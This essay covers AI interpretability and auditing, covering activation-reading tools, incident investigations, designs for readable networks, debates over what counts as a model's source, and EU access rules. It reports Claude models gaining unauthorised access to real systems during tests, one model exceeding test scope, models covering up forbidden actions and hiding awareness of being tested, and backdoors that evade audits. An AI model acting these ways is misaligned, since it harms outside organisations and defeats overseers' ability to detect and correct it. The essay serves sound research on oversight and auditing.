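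In 2026, Anthropic used the tool that describes activations in English while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, the model represented the foreign language well before writing any of it.

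This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples, with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. It's a good example of a partial audit because the researchers didn't have to trust the descriptions. They used them to decide where to look, and anyone with access to the data could then see the fault.

The tool also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. This is harder to confirm because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed in the expected direction. Signs of test awareness were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. In training transcripts of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions revealed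 unwritten reasoning about how the model's answers would be graded.

### Investigations after an incident

Investigating a known failure is easier than auditing a model, because the investigator has a specific conversation to examine. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put a lot of work into such investigations.

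Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four times that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The outside company that built the tests had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic at first reported only three incidents. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent missed a set that should have been included. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found the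 same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first that nothing as serious was missed, but an investigator who relies on it still has to trust both the scan and Claude's judgement.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident, which took place during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen nothing wrong about 31% of the time.

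### METR's view of the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines four kinds of evidence to support one of its main claims, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its own alignment assessment each lead it to call such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments in which it deliberately designed training to produce bad behaviour, and the particular training these models received, each lead it to say "somewhat unlikely". The overall claim is stronger than any of these four judgements, so it depends heavily on whether the four kinds of evidence could be wrong for the same reason. If models can recognise tests, for instance, the results might be misleading for both the earlier models and the current ones.

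Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

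The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed none, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their judgement is still the most useful outside opinion on how much these partial audits establish about a leading company's models. They also judged that the reassurance would be short-lived, because each new generation of models is more capable.

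### How much of a model is enough

A complete account of a network would make clean audit results much stronger, and researchers have argued for years about whether to pursue one. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive by then, and that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how such important systems work.

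This goal is less demanding than a complete audit, because "most" allows exceptions. The *AuditBench* results suggest the goal is still some way off. On the easiest group of models, white-box tools brought the average success rate to just under half.

Some researchers think an explanation has to be nearly complete before it can rule anything out. A sceptic argued this to Neel Nanda in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Suppose researchers replace parts of GPT-4 with their explanation of those parts and measure how much of its ability to predict text survives. By the sceptic's rough calculation, if less than 98% survives, the result is no better than GPT-3.5. As with sparse autoencoders, the missing part could be what makes the stronger model dangerous. The sceptic thought an explanation would need to preserve about 99% of the performance.

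Nanda replied that the important differences between the two models might lie in a few crucial places, which an average would not reveal. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed 99%, because he expected models to consist of many simple rules that interact in messy ways. His best example was a single attention head, one small part of GPT-2 Small, for which researchers could explain 77% of the effect.

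Two years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead." In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still feels far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to reduce their reconstruction error without knowing how small it needed to be or what reducing it would make possible.

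The team now tests each project on a concrete task that stands in for a safety goal, using the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as its example. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better in that experiment than more complex methods.

One reader objected that people can rarely say in advance what an important discovery will be good for, and asked how Newton or Darwin would have fared under such a rule. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, and does not want everyone to stop pursuing it.

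Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the ambitious programme later in December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He first argues that understanding a model's mechanism helps when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming. He compares outside tests to adding print statements to faulty code, which gives a few clues at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which shows at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. His second argument is that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

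Gao also argues that researchers can measure the ambitious programme's progress by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and seeing how much the model's performance suffers. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests that he and his colleagues can devise. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement. For an auditor in 2026, it is mostly a warning, because a method with that score can't support a claim about the whole network.

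A commenter on Gao's post raised a more basic difficulty. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so perhaps the aim should be to answer any specific question about it, given enough time. But answering even one question with certainty requires an account of the whole model, to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would invalidate the answer. The commenter used to hope that people could get robust answers without that certainty, but had grown less optimistic, partly because some parts of a network compensate when researchers remove others. I think this is the best objection to the ambitious programme as a route to a complete audit, though it doesn't undermine Gao's claim that deeper understanding would make partial audits better.

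Over the following year, Anthropic's interpretability team made a change similar to Google DeepMind's, and Lindsey explained why on 3 December 2026. Claude models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needed people who could find the causes and explain them publicly. The team also wants to develop monitors that inspect activations directly, because models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

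The ambitious programme still interests companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

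## Networks designed to be readable

Auditors mostly work with networks that developers trained for performance alone. A developer could instead plan for inspection by limiting a network's connections, routing its answers through named concepts, writing its weights directly, or replacing it with an ordinary program. Each approach makes something readable, but the only one that has reached billions of parameters, the concept bottleneck, leaves most of the computation opaque.

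### Transformers made mostly of zeros

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, the code keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The code starts with a full network and removes connections gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

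To find the circuit for a task, the researchers search for the smallest set of parts that can still do it when everything else stays frozen at its average activation. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this as follows:

1. One early neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
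3. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes a double mark the more likely output, and a negative value a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and the points where they read or write) and nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

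Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The full model did close long nested lists with one bracket too few, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

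An auditor can also use zero weights to rule out some effects for every input, including text that nobody has tried. If the weight from one neuron to another is zero, the first can't directly affect the second, though it may still do so through other neurons. In ordinary networks, overlapping features can produce connections with no useful function. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* counts the certain absence of these "interference weights" as the method's big advantage.

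Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that an H100 processor performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

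### Small circuits can mislead

A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can produce ones the model doesn't really use. In one nonsensical test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

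A commenter on the replication suggested how this can happen. Suppose one node adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, so they cancel out. If the search deletes the second, the first becomes a "circuit" for that word. Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruins its performance on the task. That check alone can't rule out this problem, because deleting the first node would leave the second subtracting 5, which also changes the answer.

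Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him", matching the first name. The search for a small circuit used only prompts whose two names differed in gender, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well, and the search often found a circuit that followed this rule. When both names had the same gender, those circuits were nearly always wrong, but the original model was right 81% of the time, so an auditor who trusted such a circuit would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

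These results are evidence against the search method, not against training with zeros. The replication also mostly set deleted nodes to zero. Freezing them at their averages, as OpenAI did, might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

### Asking what every weight is for

A circuit covers one task, but a complete audit needs an account of all the weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual nonzero weights. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech".

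They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
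| An ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. Counting the zeros as understood would raise that model's score above 99%, so a percentage of "explained weights" can be very misleading. Even where a rule exists, it describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes.

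Another design limits how many neurons can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any token. A language model given only a description of a neuron was right 86.6% of the time about whether a passage activated it. The figure was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss, and guessing would give 50%. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one, and the restriction doesn't apply to its attention layers.

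Korznikov and colleagues also used this model to test sparse autoencoders, since its neurons provide known directions to recover. They gave an autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, but its directions matched the true ones with an average score of only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, the kind of substitute that circuit tracing relies on, scored 0.709.

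### Forcing predictions through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose a set of named concepts before training. A bird classifier might first score "red breast" and "thin beak", then use only those scores to classify the bird as a robin. An auditor can see which concepts led to the answer, and can change a score to test whether the answer changes.

The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, and its only concept is "this is a 3". It could give 3s a score of 0.99, other odd digits 0.02 and even digits 0.01. Both low scores mean "almost certainly not a 3", but the last step of the network can use the difference between them to classify every digit correctly. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei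 and colleagues in which a network predicted odd and even digits accurately from two uninformative concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Y is the correct answer, C is the concept's true label, Ĉ is the network's score for it, and I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If all ten digits are equally common, the true label "is a 3" gives about 0.11 bits of information about whether the digit is odd, while the three scores above give a full bit.

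Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this kind of leakage, but it can also make the network less accurate. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strict bottleneck may discard information the task needs if no concept covers it. When scores do leak information, manually correcting a wrong score can lower accuracy, because it removes hidden information the network was relying on, according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

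Researchers can detect some leakage by scrambling the concepts, since a network that uses their meanings should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one existing design leaks strongly and that its own design shows no sign of leakage in such tests. Those tests used image classifiers, whose outputs are far simpler than those of language models.

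### A language model with 33,000 concepts

The largest network of this kind discussed here is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that they first used language models to build a list of over 33,000 concepts and label the training text with them. A module near the end of the network then splits its internal state into three parts, so that the score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

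score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts have names from the list. The unknown ones are extra, unnamed directions that the network develops during training. Suppose the known concepts add 3 to the score for "goalkeeper", the unknown ones add 2 and the remainder subtracts 1. The score is 4, and an auditor can see exactly how much of it came from a named concept such as "association football".

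Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions. In the "goalkeeper" example, the same calculation gives (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1), or 83%. But only half of that example's total comes from named concepts, so 87.6% is an upper limit on what the named concepts explain.

The names can be incomplete too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes hidden information about gender. An auditor would misunderstand the arithmetic even though it was correct. To discourage hidden information like this, they sometimes replace the network's own concept scores with the correct labels during training. A language model compared a sample of concept names with the words those concepts promote and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average.

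The concept module adds much less overhead than weight sparsity does. It accounts for about 4% of the parameters, and Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The overhead is low partly because the module leaves the rest of the network unchanged. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active, and Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim to make the entire model understandable. A backdoor in the transformer could respond to a trigger by activating ordinary concepts. The auditor would see which concepts produced the harmful answer but not why they were active.

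### Writing the weights instead of training them

A programmer can avoid this opacity by writing a readable program and converting it into weights. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. For example, a program might calculate, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are opening brackets. An attention head can compute this by giving equal weight to every symbol so far and averaging a signal that is 1 at opening brackets and 0 elsewhere. For the sequence "( ( a )", it gives 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2.

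A network like this has source code, which the auditor can read instead of the weights. But somebody has to know how to write the program, and nobody knows how to write one that can hold a conversation.

Language models can now write code that sets a transformer's weights without any training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to do this, then test and revise the transformer. All 26 runs with Opus 5.5 on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest networks that were fully accurate during the search had a median of 166 parameters.

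One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. From 12 and 18, it goes to 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, and finally 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The network repeats this step 1,000 times, which is exactly enough for 999 and 1. Given 5,000 and 1, it would stop at 4,000 and 1. An auditor who reads the method can spot this limit immediately, but the tests can't reveal it because they use numbers of only three digits.

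Mehta and colleagues tested readability by having Opus 5.5 describe each network in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the network using only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks were perfect on the algorithmic tasks and lost an average of about 1.4 percentage points on four language tasks.

The perfect scores are weak evidence, because Opus 5.5 can solve the algorithmic tasks without help. The sizes are more informative, since rebuilt algorithmic networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while networks built without a description had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions therefore conveyed how the originals worked, not just what they were for. The evidence from the language tasks is more modest, with a correlation of 0.74 between the rebuilt networks' answers and the originals', compared with 0.51 without a description.

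Being able to read a network helped Mehta and colleagues when they built models to predict brain activity from stories. One model's score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, above a standard language model's 0.079, but its new features recorded only each word's position in the story. Those features predicted a pattern, unrelated to language, that appeared at the start and end of every brain scan. Once the researchers had found this pattern, they could remove it.

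Written networks still perform worse than trained ones on tasks for which nobody knows a good algorithm. The network for judging sentiment uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for words such as "not". On a task that involved recognising paraphrases, the written networks did worse than always giving the most common answer. A written model of the visual system matched a trained network in early visual areas, but in later areas it scored 0.317 and the trained network scored 0.391. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that writing networks with many layers of increasingly abstract features remains an open problem. Astra's poor results at writing a digit recogniser also suggest that this is difficult.

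### Running the program instead of the network

Another option is to train a network as usual, extract a program from it and run the program instead. For the temperature alarm, the program would be one line:

sound = abs(x1 − x2) > 10

An auditor who relies on a program extracted from a network has to show that the two agree on every input if the developer keeps running the network. The auditor doesn't need to show this if the developer runs the program instead, because whatever the extraction missed can't affect anyone. A missed backdoor would disappear along with the network, and a copied one would be somewhere in the code. The developer would also lose any useful ability that the extraction missed.

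Any network can be written as a program that lists all its weights as constants. With a trillion constants, that program would be no easier to read than the network, so readable code requires a shorter program. *Learning Transformer Programs*, which Mehta and colleagues cite, makes this easier by restricting transformers during training so that software can convert them to readable code. They also cite work that attempts the conversion after training. The Breakout network that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra translated began as a written strategy.

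As an intermediate step, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on the colon after "while True", had a weaker effect. These results show only that the two models represent a few things in corresponding ways, though the sparse model might eventually serve as a readable replacement for the ordinary one.

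### When there are millions of readable parts

The table compares the four approaches. The figures for scale refer to the examples discussed here.

| Approach | Largest scale | Performance lost | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | About 42 million nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability | Most nonzero weights |
| Concept bottlenecks | 8 billion parameters | Benchmark average within about 10% of models trained with more computation | The transformer that activates the concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder |
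| Compiled or written networks | About 190,000 parameters for language tasks | None on the algorithmic tasks; large where no good algorithm is known | Little inside the network, but behaviour beyond the tests may be unknown |
| Extracted programs | A network of 20,486 weights | None in the 49,189 states tested | Nothing if the program replaces the network; otherwise, any difference between them |

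The figure in the first row comes from *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), which trained models with about 416 million weights, of which up to 90% were zero. Size alone doesn't show that the parts stayed readable. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as a challenge.

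Some evidence is encouraging. In Guide Labs' smaller models, all four measures of readability improved with more computation, although Steerling-8B's 87.6% was below the 91.5% that one version of the trend predicted. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same performance. Their largest model has five layers and only generates simple stories, so the estimate may not hold for more capable models.

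Researchers also tend to publish the parts they can read. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. He and his colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. At that rate, 100,000 circuits would take one person about 400 years, though AI agents could work much faster.

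An auditor would also have to work out how the parts combine, as with readable neurons. Engineers can maintain millions of lines of software partly because well-designed modules limit what each part can affect, so they don't have to reread everything after each change. Zero weights limit this only weakly. If each neuron feeds ten others, its influence can reach up to a million neurons in six steps. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

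When leogao (2025) posted *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that explanations of complex behaviour would be extremely large even if the method works well, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a model could be designed so that each part is readable, but people still might not understand the whole.

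## What counts as the source of a model, and who may inspect it

A network compiled from a readable program has source code in the ordinary sense, and an auditor can ask to see it. It is much less clear what the auditor should ask for if the weights came from training. This matters because software licences, European law and several trade agreements grant or limit access to "source code", mostly in terms that suit ordinary programs.

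### The preferred form for making changes

The *GNU General Public License version 3*, a free-software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as any other form. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) has nearly the same test and excludes intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator. The test is easy to apply to most software because programmers prefer to edit the original program rather than the binary produced from it.

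The test gives conflicting results for a weight file. Developers often change models by fine-tuning them, which means training the existing weights a little further on new examples. They can do this without the original training data, which suggests that the weights are source. But nobody can read the weights as they would read a program, and training code produced them from data, much as a compiler produces a binary from source code.

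The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* adds that whatever form a developer changes is the source of that developer's version. A binary can count as source only if its developer always maintains it by patching and has no real source code for it. Someone who downloads a model and only ever fine-tunes it nearly meets that condition. The company that trained the model usually doesn't, because it can retrain it from the original data. The same file could therefore be source code for one developer and object code for another.

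Whether a network's weights count as its source depends largely on how people would modify it, as two networks from earlier sections show. To make the temperature alarm compute plain subtraction, an engineer would change one weight from 1 to −1, so its weights are the natural thing to edit. The designers of Jane Street's puzzle network would presumably change their plan and regenerate its layers, so its weights are more like object code.

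In *Machine learning and copyleft*, Hartley (2016) asked what would happen if somebody improved a free training program, trained a model with it and published the model without the improved program. Users could run the model but couldn't retrain it the same way. Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), replied the same year that the training program is effectively a compiler, the dataset is the source code and the trained model is the object code.

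Comparing training data to source code works well for deciding what a developer should hand over. It works less well for auditing, because programmers write source code to specify what a program will do, while the people who wrote the web pages in the training data were not specifying a chatbot's behavior.

### How the OSI, the FSF and Debian answer

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a separate definition for AI in October 2024. The Open Source Initiative requires a developer to release three things:

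- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The data information must describe all the training data and list where to get any that is public or for sale, but the developer does not have to release the data itself. The same rule covers "Open Source weights", so a weight file alone does not qualify under any licence. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI explains that training data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one.

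FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) quotes two critics of the OSI's definition. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it "makes no sense", because the training data is a neural network's source code. Bruce Perens, who is credited with writing the original open-source definition, would simply apply that definition to the data. In the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), Bradley Kuhn objects that the OSI does not require developers to make large language models reproducible. He attributes this to the OSI's belief that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless.

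Kuhn's objection matters for an audit. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains a model on a few hundred poisoned examples that give it a backdoor. An outsider who follows the description and collects similar data may build an equally capable model without the backdoor. Examining that model would reveal nothing about the backdoor in the original.

The FSF asks for more. In a 2024 statement quoted by FOSS Force, it says that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data and the scripts that process it respect the four freedoms (to run, to study and change, to share, and to share changed versions). However, the FSF has moved away from Stallman's comparison. In their 2025 slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, Kooyman and Siewicz write that the non-software parts of such a system have no equivalent of source code. They still want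 the data to be free, so that users can retrain the system from scratch as well as fine-tune it.

*FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a reply from the OSI's side, welcomed this as agreement on a fundamental point. The two organisations agree about the word "source" but still differ over what a developer has to release. Their positions are closest on private data. The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold medical records. It would still call the resulting application nonfree, but using it could be excusable if it did a vital job such as diagnosing disease, its software was free and users could retrain it.

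The FSF's demands were much the same in 2026. In March, the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give users the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April the FSF criticised licences that forbid harmful uses of AI, partly because they require none of these things.

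Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, allows only software that meets its free-software guidelines in the "main" section of its archive. In April 2025, Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) to keep out any model released without its original training data or training program.

According to the rationale Debian published with the proposal, fine-tuning is only one kind of modification. A user may also want to change the architecture, lengthen the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) or support a new language by changing how the model divides text into tokens. These examples slightly overstate the case, since developers do add vocabulary and lengthen context windows by training released weights further. The argument about removing data is stronger. Someone with the training set can delete a harmful document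 and retrain, but nobody knows how to cleanly remove one document's influence from the weights.

The rationale also considers security updates. When an ordinary program is updated, a reviewer can read the changed lines and judge whether they fix the fault. An update to a model may change every number in the file, and a reviewer without the data and training code has no comparable way to see what the update does.

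Debian's developers disagreed about whether a model's source includes its training data. One mailing-list reply, *Re* (2025), compares two rival drafts, one titled "Training data is not source code" and the other based on whether people can modify the model in practice. Stoutner (2025), in *Re*, counted training data as one of the preferred forms for modification and suggested putting models without it in Debian's "non-free" section. In an earlier exchange, *Re*, Sam Johnston wanted to judge by what authors actually do to modify models, and predicted that some would use the training data.

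A longer reply, *Re* (2025), argues that source code should also be auditable and show how the software was made, and that weights don't meet this standard. Its author expects companies to have a financial motive to train advertising into models, and thinks access to the training data makes this possible, though not easy, to detect. The evidence on audits partly supports this. The training data revealed the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game, but subliminal learning leaves no visible sign in the data.

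Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready to vote. Debian has still not voted on what counts as a model's source. Its August 2026 vote on AI was about whether contributors may use language models in their work, and none of the eight options in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) would have settled what a model's source is.

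### Three kinds of release

The table applies these positions to three releases. The Debian column uses the withdrawn proposal.

| What the developer releases | OSI | FSF | Debian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with code to run them | Not open source | Nonfree | Not in "main" |
| Weights and training code | Not open source without data information | Nonfree | Not in "main" |
| Weights, all code, data and checkpoints (Olmo 3) | Very probably open source | Free only if the training texts are free | Passes this rule, but the texts' licences could still keep it out |

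Most models that people call open are in the first row, and their release gives outsiders full white-box access. FOSS Force describes an Open Weight Definition that requires the weights in the form practitioners use and prohibits deliberate obfuscation. These requirements help an auditor, but they leave the model's history unexplained.

Adding the training code reveals the objective and the settings but not the data, so an outsider still couldn't check whether someone had inserted poisoned examples.

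The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, its code and checkpoints from several stages of training. An outsider can search the data for a suspicious phrase or rerun parts of the training between checkpoints, but can't read all the data. The main training mix has about 6 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 34,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

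Even this release may not satisfy the FSF. The institute put an open licence on the collection, but much of the text comes from web pages whose authors still hold the copyright. Requiring every document to be free would exclude nearly every capable language model, which the OSI wanted to avoid. An auditor, though, needs access to the text much more than permission to republish it.

### What European authorities may demand

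The developers of many leading commercial models release neither the weights nor the data, so outsiders can inspect these only if the developer consents or a law allows it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the strongest powers over "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit.

Under Article 74(12), national market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. Article 74(13) lets them demand the source code too, but only with a reasoned request and if two conditions hold:

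1. They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. They have exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

This order makes sense for machine learning, because much of a model's behaviour can't be determined from the code alone. An authority could still settle some questions quickly by reading the code. For example, it could find a rule that rejects certain applicants before the network processes their data.

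The requirements in the first condition were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an authority has little basis for a request under Article 74(13), because it can't assess a system against requirements that don't yet apply.

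The Act does not define "source code", but its wording elsewhere suggests that the term does not include weights. Annex VII lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify some systems before sale, ask for the "training and trained models", including the relevant parameters, if other means fail. In the same passage, the European Commission's 2021 draft gave them access to "source code" instead. Article 53, on general-purpose models, also refers explicitly to "the weights". A provider could therefore argue that Article 74(13) covers only its programs.

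The EU's general 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets an authority demand technical information and access to embedded software, which could plausibly include weights. For a small credit model, the authority might not need the provider's weights, because it could retrain the model from the training data, code and settings and compare the two models' decisions. Retraining would not work for a large language model. A notified body has a right to see the parameters, but that helps only with the few kinds of system, mainly biometric ones, that may need outside certification.

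Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents it requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This power has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

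Here the dispute over "source code" matters less, because the Commission may request access to the model itself. The extent of that access is unsettled. An ordinary interface would limit evaluators to black-box tests. De facto white-box access, in which the provider runs the evaluators' analyses on its own machines, would also let them look for dormant capabilities and check whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Either way, evaluators would have to trust that the provider was running the deployed model.

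### California's law and the trade agreements

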